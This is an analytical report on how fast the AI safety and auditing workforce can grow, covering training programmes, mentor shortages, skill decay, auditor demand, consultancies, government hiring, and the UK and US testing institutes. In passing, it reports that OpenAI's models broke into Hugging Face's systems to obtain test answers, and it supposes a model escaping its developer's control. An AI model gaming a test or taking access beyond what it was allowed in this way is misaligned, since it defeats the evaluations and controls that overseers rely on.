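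80,000 Hours applies a similar discount. It says that nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot had reached now work full time on AI safety, and assumes the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to do so. This gives the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. Assuming 2% instead would give about 20 careers, and 30% would give about 300. BlueDot's website now says that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. If that held for all 10,000 alumni, it would mean 2,500 people, about as many as Erwan counts in the entire field. The phrase therefore presumably covers more than full-time AI safety jobs.

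Bringing someone in sooner still adds to preparedness. A researcher who starts in 2027 instead of 2029 does two more years of work and is available if demand spikes in between. A programme can also help its graduates without adding anyone to the field. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. A reference may only decide which of two good candidates gets a job. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that their views on what helped them are not a controlled estimate.

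A better test would be to track applicants whom a programme narrowly rejected. About 600 people reached the last stage of selection for the MATS summer fellowship, so there should be many near misses. If they entered the field almost as often as those narrowly accepted, the programme would mostly be selecting people who would have succeeded anyway. Choosing by lottery among candidates of similar quality would give clearer evidence, with little loss to the programme.

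### When mentors are the limit

MATS attributes the highly competitive selection to a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors before quality drops, even when there is money for more, so organisations prefer to hire people who need little supervision. A simple model, with all its inputs invented, shows how much the length of training matters if mentors are the only limit.

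Let M be the number of mentors. Each year, a group equal to 20% of the existing mentors starts training to become mentors, and 10% of mentors leave. If training took no time, M would grow by 10% a year. If it takes three years, today's new mentors come from the intake of three years ago, when there were fewer mentors to teach them:

dM/dt = 0.2 × M(t − 3) − 0.1 × M(t)

When M grows steadily at a rate r, M(t − 3) equals M(t) × e^(−3r). Substituting this and dividing by M(t) gives

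r = 0.2 × e^(−3r) − 0.1

The solution is about 0.065, so the delay alone cuts growth from 10% to 6.5% a year, and the number of mentors doubles in 10.7 years instead of 6.9.

| Change to the three-year model | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Training takes 18 months | 7.8% |
| 5% of mentors leave each year instead of 10% | 9.9% |
| Intake is 30% of mentors instead of 20% | 11.3% |
| Trainees also leave, at 10% a year | 3.4% |

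With these inputs, halving departures has a larger effect than halving the training time. The last row is probably the most realistic, since some trainees are bound to leave before they can teach anyone.

When demand spikes, the time it takes to train a mentor matters more than the growth rate. If 100 mentors double their intake on the day a new law passes, the field has no extra mentors for three years, and meanwhile the existing mentors have less time for the work the law requires. They may well stop teaching instead. A year without intake would leave the field 20 mentors short three years later, and those 20 would have trained others.

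The technical field has grown much faster than 6.5% a year, so the model can't fully explain its growth. The number of juniors may have grown faster than the number of mentors, which would fit the shortage that MATS found. Experienced researchers may also be joining from elsewhere, as ARENA's many doctoral students may eventually do. A spike could draw in more such people, but how quickly they could be recruited with more money is a separate question.

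The field's history shows a delay of this kind. According to Acelas's *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* (2025), an admittedly simplified account, early practitioners spent roughly 2016 to 2021 gaining skills and learning to run programmes. Much of their research may have had little direct effect, but they were ready to recruit and teach newcomers when interest in AI surged from 2022.

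### How trained people are lost

Skills fade when people don't use them. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 results from 53 articles, found almost no loss immediately after training but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person had fallen to a level that about 92% of the group had exceeded just after training. People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demand accuracy than on those that demand speed. This matters for people who judge evaluation results, because their work is cognitive and demands accuracy.

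Later research gives reasons to doubt that the loss is always so large. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review of 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component, notes that earlier reviews used a modest number of studies, most with short gaps in practice. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis, found only modest decay on complex tasks, though longer gaps and heavier cognitive demands made it worse. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners who had learned to stitch tiny tubes still had, after a year, an estimated 76% of their gain in speed and 60% of their gain in rated quality. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on AI evaluators.

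This kind of loss matters mainly for a reserve, whose members don't do the work every week. Most of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni must be working outside AI safety, since there are more of them than there are people in the field. An organisation that hopes to call on them in an emergency should plan for refresher training, or hold regular exercises so that they need less of it.

People also leave the field, and the evidence on how many is poor. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) found that 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, but only 46% of alumni responded. The true share could be anywhere from 36% (if no non-respondents were doing such work) to 90% (if all were). Neither the 80% nor the 78% is a yearly departure rate, and some alumni may never have entered the field. If the 20% outside MATS's 80% figure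 had all entered the field and then left over two years, the loss would be about 11% a year.

Some of those who leave use what they learned to make AI more capable. In MATS's 2024 survey, three alumni from its early cohorts said they worked on AI capabilities. Two of them were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model, and one combined this with alignment work.

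New methods can make a skill obsolete even for someone who stays in the job and practises it daily. Some teams at frontier AI companies told MATS that the way they work had "completely changed" in three years, as AI agents began to build whole features on their own. The ARENA course has recently added a chapter on alignment science, new techniques for examining a model's internal workings, and material on AI control (keeping a model safe even if it is trying to cause harm). Someone who took the course a few years ago would have learned little of this.

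Judgement seems to stay useful for longer than knowledge of particular tools. MATS heard that senior engineers get more from AI coding agents than juniors do, because they notice when the code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. Employers expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If they stop hiring them, they will lose one of the main ways people have acquired that judgement.

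## Buying expertise at short notice

Anyone who needs trained people sooner than a programme can produce them has to hire people who already have the skills. Six AI companies are now in that position, with a four-week deadline. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House that each would set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

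### The demand for auditors in late 2026

The companies signed the White House accord in September, when it contained four commitments and no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the rest of the new timetable. By 31 December each company is also due to announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The pledges are still voluntary. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, which makes the promise weaker but easier to staff, since auditors who sign contracts in the same month can spread the work over the following year.

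State legislatures and members of Congress want audits too. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes one state law and two bills.

| Source of demand | Work for outside auditors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Monitoring model safety at six companies | Voluntary; hiring due by 31 December |
| Illinois | Checking companies against their own safety promises | Passed in July |
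| Massachusetts, Mass Wins Act | Yearly compliance audits, plus evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months | Before a conference of the two chambers in November |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | Judging whether the largest companies' safety practices are good enough | Unlikely to pass in this Congress |

Illinois requires checks on whether a company has kept its written promises. These checks resemble the compliance work that audit firms do in other industries, but judging whether the promises were good enough takes someone who knows how safety measures fail.

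The Massachusetts bill would create the most work. If it applied to the six companies in the accord, and each evaluation covered one company, it would require six audits and eighteen evaluations a year. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023, or about four a year. The comparison is rough because the reports vary in size, but one organisation like METR could not do all the work.

Irwin concludes that too few people have the right skills to run a system as demanding as the Massachusetts one, and that training more may take longer than many realise. She interviewed Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits. Purser called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois had required an audit by a profession that does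 not exist.

There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. If building a frontier model took ten kinds of specialist, six simultaneous audits would need at least sixty people, one of each kind per audit.

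The companies will probably find someone to hire anyway. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, already sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article about a loophole in the accord, the firm's chief executive, Desai (2026), asked who audits the auditors. Her firm stands to gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but her question is fair. A company can meet a hiring deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor lacks the skills on Chiodo's list.

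### METR's hiring problem

METR can raise the money it needs but can't hire as many people as it wants. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) reports in Chinese on a Business Insider article about a July visit to METR's Berkeley office. At the time, METR had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said that ideally the team would be many times larger and that the real limit was the supply of talented people. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said he would be very happy if the whole field had ten times as many people.

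METR has grown since its undated job advert, *Head of People*, put the team at about 20, but it has long treated hiring as a constraint on auditing. In a forum post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it denied having claimed to audit anyone and said that expanding into auditing would depend partly on finding the right people without taking staff away from its main work, the science of evaluation.

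An employer who offers enough can nearly always attract someone, so "talent, not money" can't be the whole explanation. Company shares may explain part of the shortage. On its careers page, METR promises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, but its president, Chris Painter, pointed out that it cannot offer shares, which may be worth more than the salary for an employee of a fast-growing AI company. Painter also thought that more of these employees might join if governments set clear rules, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If he is right, some of the evaluators the field needs already work at AI companies but are reluctant to move, and a law could bring them in faster than a training programme could, although some would come from a company's own safety team.

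Barnes and Painter are also recruiting, which gives them a reason to publicise a shortage. Figures on how long METR's vacancies stay open, or how many finalists turn down an offer, would be stronger evidence.

Several clients can want the same few experts at once. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain the answers to a test. It asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI credits to analyse the evidence. During the investigation OpenAI raised the team's processing limit tenfold, from 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute to 180 million and then 400 million, while the number of experienced investigators stayed small. Irwin reports that news came in October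 of employee-style access for six METR staff, about a sixth of its team of 35.

The evaluation organisations also draw on each other's people. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looked at the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an alliance of such organisations, and kept finding the same names. For example, a METR board member and former chief operating officer had also been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. The head of a third organisation, Guidelight, once worked at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman argues that this overlap makes the evaluators less independent than they seem. One would also expect it in a field with few experienced people. The Center for a New American Security (2025) found technical expertise in advanced AI concentrated in a handful of companies, so an auditor that needs people quickly may have to recruit them from the companies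 it will audit.

### Hiring consultants

Engineers outside the field are a larger source. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for them in IT consultancies, which hire out skilled staff. Coefficient Giving funded the study. The team screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning consulting. Together, these had about 3.27 million employees. The team then looked for people who could train a language model from scratch, turn a written method into working code and diagnose failed training runs.

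The central estimate was 1,121 such people, or about one employee in 2,900. The 80% interval runs from 252 to 3,165.

| Size of firm | Firms | Estimated researchers | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 employees | 284 | 166 | 28–420 |
| 100–999 | 76 | 398 | 134–823 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 23 | 154 | 32–446 |
| 10,000 or more | 20 | 401 | 57–1,474 |

Eighty-one firms accounted for 890 of the 1,121 people, and the team found nobody at 126 firms. A buyer who approached consultancies at random would therefore waste a lot of time.

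The estimates come from LinkedIn profiles. Three keyword filters classified the employees, as did three language models for all but the largest firms, and a statistical model combined the results. Two reviewers labelled 585 CVs by hand to calibrate the statistical model. On those CVs, the combined method identified 79% of the experts and wrongly accepted about 7% of the others.

An error rate of 7% is a serious problem when experts are rare. A positive result multiplies the odds that someone is an expert by about eleven. For firms with more than 10,000 employees, the model assumed an average of one expert per thousand employees, so a positive result raises the chance to only about 1%. For firms with fewer than 100 employees, it assumed one in ten, and the same result raises the chance to 54%. The figure for the largest firms therefore depends heavily on the starting assumption. The method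 can also miss people. It found nine machine-learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which Schons and colleagues call implausibly low and attribute to assumptions meant for consultancies.

Even if the central estimate is right, many of the 1,121 will be busy with other clients. The group would still be a large addition to a field that, by the usual count, had 600 technical people in 2025.

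To test whether consultancies could do safety research, the team approached 97 companies, 57 of which were outside the 403. It made contact with 47, received 20 applications and gave eight firms a three-day trial in July and August 2025. Each firm supplied the equivalent of two full-time people. The task concerned unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. The firms had to extend an existing algorithm to remove data in successive portions, then build it into code for evaluating unlearning methods.

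Two machine-learning researchers scored the work, weighting technical correctness most heavily and experimental rigour second. Three firms scored above 90% and earned a recommendation. Two scored between 50% and 70% and earned a conditional recommendation, and three scored below 50%. The AI agents that attempted the task that year all failed. Two firms worked for free, and the others charged between $45 and $350 an hour. At those rates, 48 hours of work cost between about $2,200 and $16,800.

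The trial can show that capable teams exist for hire, but eight firms are too few to show how common they are. Five of the eight passed, or 63%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 24% to 91%. That interval applies only to firms like these, which had applied and been selected. They were competing for a two-month contract, so they had good reason to send their best people. If every other company approached would have failed, the pass rate would be five out of 97. The trial also can't confirm the headcount, because more than half of the companies approached were not among those counted. It had no comparison group of researchers from universities or AI companies.

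The trial also gave the firms a research task that someone else had already chosen. Schons and colleagues noticed that even highly competent consultancies wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the outcome and own the direction of the research. One likely reason is that a consultancy's client normally knows what it wants and can tell whether it has received it, whereas in safety research, deciding what to aim for is much of the job. If unlearning fails, for example, the fault may be in the code or in the whole approach, and engineers who are new to the subject can fix the code but have little basis for recognising that the approach is wrong.

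This need limits how many consultants the field can use. If one research lead can direct six consultants, 1,121 consultants would need 187 leads, and MATS found that such leads are already in short supply. There are also practical obstacles. Smaller firms told the team that they lacked spare capacity, and larger ones had minimum contract sizes.

### What extra money does to pay

Hiring many auditors would not be very expensive by the AI industry's standards. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, and had raised $7.5 million by January. The full budget is about $464,000 per person per year. A hundred people at that rate would cost about $46 million a year, which the six companies in the accord could easily pay together. Whether the money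 would add a hundred auditors to the field depends on how much the pay would increase the supply.

Let L be the number of people doing the work, w their pay, and ε the elasticity of supply, roughly the percentage by which L rises when w rises by 1%. Then L is proportional to w^ε, and total spending, wL, is proportional to w^(1+ε). Doubling spending therefore multiplies pay by 2^(1/(1+ε)) and the number of people by 2^(ε/(1+ε)).

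| Elasticity of supply | Extra people when spending doubles | Rise in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |

These elasticities are illustrative rather than measured. Elasticity usually rises over time as people retrain or move from other fields, so the same budget might pay for very few extra people in the first month but many more after a few years.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found evidence that when the US government spent more on research, a significant part of the increase went into higher wages for scientists. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the supply of scientists responds slowly to demand. Wages rose especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee calculated that conventional estimates of what research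 spending achieves might therefore be 30 to 50% too high. Companies that received no government money also had to pay more for scientists, which could lead them to do less research.

His result applies unevenly to AI auditing. Auditors employ only a tiny share of machine-learning engineers, so their demand barely affects engineers' pay, and they can probably hire more engineers at the going rate. But few people have already led evaluations of frontier models, so a sudden rise in auditors' budgets would mostly bid up those people's salaries.

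Rapid growth can also harm the people it attracts. The US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, its main funder of medical research, between 1998 and 2003, then growth slowed sharply. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen, in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), found that the rise and the slowdown caused substantial problems in the job market for researchers, particularly younger ones. Scientists who had trained while money was plentiful later had to compete for scarcer grants.

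A young engineer thinking of becoming an AI auditor faces a similar risk. Voluntary pledges with no completion date are a poor basis for a career, and the Massachusetts bill may not pass. A gradual rise in demand, fixed by law, would be safer. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, told Irwin that they were drafting a bill with a transition period, during which the government would do some of the auditing while independent auditors built up their capacity. The government would need its own auditors for this.

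### Hiring into government

The *AI Talent Surge Progress Report* (2024) describes a US government drive, begun under an executive order on AI, to recruit AI specialists who would bring AI into public services and build the government's capacity to regulate it. Emergencies instead require outside experts who can join at once for a short time. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues concluded in the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) that the government has neither enough specialists in AI security nor the means to bring them in quickly. The teams it does have, such as those at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national laboratories, are small and overextended.

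O'Brien and colleagues consider it unrealistic to avoid the problem by keeping a permanent staff large enough for any emergency. Hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would cost too much, and existing pay ceilings probably rule out such salaries anyway. The people with the most current knowledge also tend to work at the AI companies. That leaves temporary appointments, for which O'Brien and colleagues find three promising legal routes.

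| Route | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency and the home employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from companies | The appointee may not do work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | No way to share the cost |

Even these expedited routes routinely take three to six months. If a model escapes its developer's control in December and an agency wants an engineer from an AI company that day, it cannot use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, because the engineer's employer is a for-profit company. Either of the other routes will probably take until spring.

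She may also need a security clearance, which in most cases only US citizens can get. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence takes from six months to over a year. Past drug use may disqualify her or deter her from applying. Her shares in the company create a conflict of interest, and selling them is hardly worthwhile for a few weeks' public service. Some restrictions on her work could continue long after she leaves. Her employer may be reluctant to lend her, since the emergency will probably have made her more valuable there. Another agency may also be trying to recruit her.

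The engineer has had the skills for years, so most of these delays are unrelated to training. An agency can remove much of the delay by doing the paperwork before an emergency, which is much quicker than training someone new.

### Reserves and standby contracts

The most ambitious proposal in *Building AI Surge Capacity* is a national AI reserve corps, whose members would keep their ordinary jobs in companies, universities and non-profits. The government would vet and clear them in advance, appoint them for short periods as "special government employees", and give them pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Regular joint exercises would teach them to work together. O'Brien and colleagues think the corps might be enough to meet the need, but they don't expect any of their other five recommendations to be.

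A reserve would cost much less than a permanent staff. A hundred specialists at METR's top advertised salary would cost about $50 million a year. Paying the same people only for ten days of training, out of 250 working days a year, would cost about $2 million. Clearances and administration would add to that, but the saving would still be large. Since the reservists would work on AI the rest of the time, their skills would fade less than those of people who had left the field.

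However, a reserve does not add experts to the field. It gives the government first claim on people who already have jobs, and their employers will also need them in an emergency. The conflict is sharpest when the emergency starts inside an AI company, because the employees who know the model best have a stake in the outcome and experts at rival companies have a different one. A reserve of a hundred people could therefore have far fewer whom the government could use in a particular emergency. One remedy is to recruit more members than any one emergency would require, from many employers. The exercises should also test whether employers release their staff.

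Agencies can sign standby contracts with organisations as well as individuals. The report recommends that agencies list their existing contractors with relevant skills, add emergency clauses to future contracts, and pay some experts a retainer under "zero-hour" arrangements so that they can start immediately. An agency can also agree terms with several suppliers in advance and then issue orders quickly when needed. These advance agreements take a long time to set up, so they help only if the agency starts before the emergency. Contracts avoid some of the difficulties of federal hiring, though O'Brien and colleagues doubt that they would fill every gap. A standby contract is also less reliable if the firm has promised the same experts to other agencies, which may need them at the same time.

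The US government has adopted part of the reserve idea. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* discusses. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the memorandum establishes an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of leading experts from outside government. A legal analysis on Mondaq more cautiously describes the provision, in Section 5, as a proposal to create a reserve. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* welcomes the order as recognition that surge capacity is a national security need.

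The reserve in the memorandum may differ considerably from the one that O'Brien and colleagues wanted. The White House presents it as a way to strengthen the supply of talent for a national security establishment that is adopting AI faster. People who join to help agencies use AI will not necessarily know how to contain a model that has escaped. Ordering the creation of a reserve also does not give anyone a security clearance or training. A useful measure of progress would be the number of people who could start work within a week, but the government does not appear to have published that number. No agency appears to have announced zero-hour contracts for AI emergencies either.

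### What a month can buy

For several kinds of expertise, the table gives a rough judgement of what one employer can buy in a month and what the whole field gains. The entry for outside specialists rests on the least evidence.

| Expertise | What one buyer can get in a month | What the field gains in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering to a written specification | A consultancy team | New capacity, if a research lead directs it |
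| Checking compliance with written promises | An existing assessment firm | New capacity, though of uneven quality |
| Specialist knowledge, such as virology or security testing | Consultants from that profession | Some new capacity, once they learn about AI |
| Leading evaluations or research | Another employer's staff, at a high price | Almost nothing |
| Work on classified evidence | People who already have clearance | Almost nothing without a reserve |

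A company that has until 31 December to hire an auditor can meet the deadline without making the field any more capable. It can hire an assessment firm that is new to AI safety, or outbid someone else for experienced evaluators. The first option at least brings in new people, and it could work well if a few experienced evaluators choose the newcomers' tests and check their conclusions.

A buyer in a hurry should therefore keep its scarcest people off work that others can do. When an experienced evaluator spends a week repairing test software, the organisation loses a week of judgement that it can't buy back before the deadline, while a consultancy could have done the repairs for a few thousand dollars. Organisations can prepare cheaply by writing specifications for likely tasks, testing a few consultancies on them and agreeing prices in advance. Schons and colleagues needed a summer to find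 five firms they could recommend even conditionally, and a buyer who starts looking after a law has passed may not have that long.

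## Working organisations

Each consultancy in the unlearning trial could put two people on an unfamiliar problem for three days because it already employed them, owned the equipment and had someone who could agree terms. Ten experienced evaluators who first met during an emergency would have none of this. If an AI company wanted them to test an unreleased model, there would be no single organisation to sign a confidentiality agreement or be held responsible if the model leaked.

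### What an organisation adds

Ten specialists without an organisation would lack legal standing, secure machines, and a payroll and interview process for hiring an eleventh. Without a manager, nobody could decide which of two clients to refuse. They would also have no routines. When a score looks suspicious, an established team already knows who rereads the transcripts and how much evidence it takes to throw the result out, while strangers have to argue about it each time. In an organisation, people can divide the work, so a biologist can leave the servers to an engineer. An organisation's reputation can outlast its members, since a company that trusted last year's report can go back to the same evaluator after the people who wrote it have left.

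A working organisation's budget has to cover more than researchers' salaries. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated what the US government's AI testing centre would need. It allowed one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, in line with METR and the centre's British counterpart. It also put the full cost of a technical employee with a salary of $195,200 at about $350,000, so a funder who covers only salaries would pay little more than half the cost of each such employee.

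### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the British government, began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as its chair that June, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a doctorate to join.

| Date | Technical staff | Money and tests |
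|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | |
| September 2023 | A team with over 50 years' AI experience in all | |
| November 2023 | 150 years' experience in all | The taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |
| February 2024 | 23 | Tests of unreleased models have begun |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | First published test results |
| June 2025 | | £240 million in the government's Spending Review |
| March 2026 | Over 100 | More than 30 models tested so far |
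| October 2026 | | A further £120 million |

The early figures come from four progress reports that Hogarth wrote about his own organisation: the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report (2023); the second, in *Frontier AI Taskforce*; the third, in *AI Safety Institute* (2024); and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The 2026 staff count comes from the annual report of the science department, DSIT (2026). Civil Service World's *Spending Review* gives the 2025 settlement, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the October increase.

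AISI gained about three technical staff a month in its first eight months, and about the same number a month between May 2024 and March 2026, when it was a much larger team with more money. In the stock equation, this looks like steady yearly additions rather than compounding. These are net figures, so departures may hide some faster hiring.

Publishing took longer than hiring, with the first results appearing eleven months after Hogarth arrived. AISI had tested models that were already public and found that even basic jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) worked on them. By April 2026 AISI could release findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos six days after the company announced the model. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to it, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

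Much of the taskforce's early speed came from the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Hogarth reported jointly to him and to the science secretary. Sunak also released a senior official from his office, Ollie Ilott, to direct the taskforce, and announced that the leading AI companies would give it deep access to their models. The taskforce still had to follow normal Treasury spending controls.

Pay also helped the institute recruit. The Stack reported that the institute's first adverts offered £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. One AI Safety Institute advert combined an ordinary-looking base salary of £54,710 with an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, agreed to a special recruitment process. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026)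 describes the process as a successful pilot that other bodies now use.

The taskforce also had two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on secondment, and its research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford. METR, then called ARC Evals, was one of its first partners, and by February 2024 the taskforce had more than twenty. AISI grew quickly partly because other organisations had already trained people and developed tests. A government that tried to do the same during a worldwide spike would compete with several others for those organisations' help.

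Staff on loan eventually return to their employers. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped to set up the taskforce, went back to his university after six months. Permanent senior staff took longer to hire. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported that Hogarth called persuading leading researchers to join the taskforce the hardest part of the job. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, was not announced as a research director until February 2024.

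The AI Security Institute could not speed up security clearance for some of its staff. It can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who moved to London in September 2023 would typically have met the two-year requirement in late 2025 and will have to wait until 2033 to meet the ten-year one.

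Management has also lagged. AISI still had an interim director in May 2026. An undated DSIT advert for a permanent director sought someone who could design the structures, governance and culture for working at scale. It offered £100,000, while technical staff can earn up to £145,000. By the end of November the institute had two directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham is the third prime minister the institute has worked under, and the governing party has changed in that time.

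### The American centre

The US counterpart, part of the federal standards agency NIST, also dates from 2023 but has been renamed twice. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists duties much like AISI's, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

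ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. IFP, which wants Congress to spend more, puts it at about $15 million by including a temporary loan. IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything in the administration's plan for AI, or $26 million for a minimal version. NIST proposes raising the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, which would just cover the minimal version.

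The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the government appointed a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST is now also acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three senior officials to report to the White House instead.

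In June, Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its test results (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). The centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released ten days before the letter, but by November ABC News found that the centre had stopped publishing. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

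Closeness to the head of government helped AISI to start, so it can't be the whole problem. Computer Weekly reports that AISI will itself move into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and AISI too keeps much of its research private. The two organisations differ more clearly in money and continuity, though two cases can't show which matters more. Continuity matters both to an AI company deciding whether to share an unreleased model, which wants to know who will be handling it in six months, and to an evaluator with a job offer from the centre.

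The gap mattered in the spring, when Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made large-scale cyberattacks by AI much more plausible. According to IFP, the White House hastily assembled a task force, and the agency that defends American critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

### Starting small

A new organisation can also do one narrow job and leave the rest to others. AVERI, the institute that designs standards for AI audits, launched publicly in January 2026 and does not intend to become a large auditor. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* named seven staff, including himself, which is half the 14 in the institute's two-year plan. At the planned cost per person, the $7.5 million AVERI had raised towards its $13 million goal would pay 14 people for about 14 months, or seven for a little over two years. Until the rest of the money arrived, it had to choose between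 hiring the full team and offering secure contracts.

The organisation was already a registered non-profit with a board, and no donor supplied most of its income, which limits the damage if one withdraws. Its staff had helped to write a first standard for evaluators, which Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regards as an early "bronze standard". In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), he suggested that audit teams could combine people from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, safety non-profits and universities. Such a team would start without shared routines, so a detailed standard could save it weeks. However, the plan only works if someone other than the organisation employs the auditors.

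### How organisations forget

An organisation can lose ability while it is still operating. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied this in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), using monthly records from 16 American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. The yards needed fewer hours of labour per ship as they gained experience. Earlier researchers had measured experience by the total number of ships a yard had built, which assumes that no knowledge is lost. Argote and her colleagues instead modelled each month's stock of knowledge as a fraction of the previous month's stock plus new production, and estimated that fraction from the data.

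Shipyards retained an estimated 75% of their knowledge from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have about 3% of its knowledge left after a year. Staff turnover did not explain the loss, possibly because managers had divided the work into simple, standardised jobs, so a single departure mattered little. Yards that opened later began at a higher level of productivity, but they did not seem to keep learning from the others once they were running.

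The shipyards probably lost knowledge more slowly than that. Peter Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) re-examined them with better data and found a loss of roughly 4 to 6% a month, which would leave about half to three-fifths of the knowledge after a year.

Lanier Benkard found a similar result for aircraft in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000). Lockheed built 250 of its L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, and the labour needed for each plane rose again after production slowed. Benkard estimated that the company lost 39% of its experience a year, equivalent to the 50% continuous decay rate in the tables above. He thought turnover was a likely cause. When Lockheed laid off workers, union rules let senior staff take the jobs of junior ones, so one layoff could put several people into unfamiliar work. Experience also carried over only partly to a new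 version of the plane.

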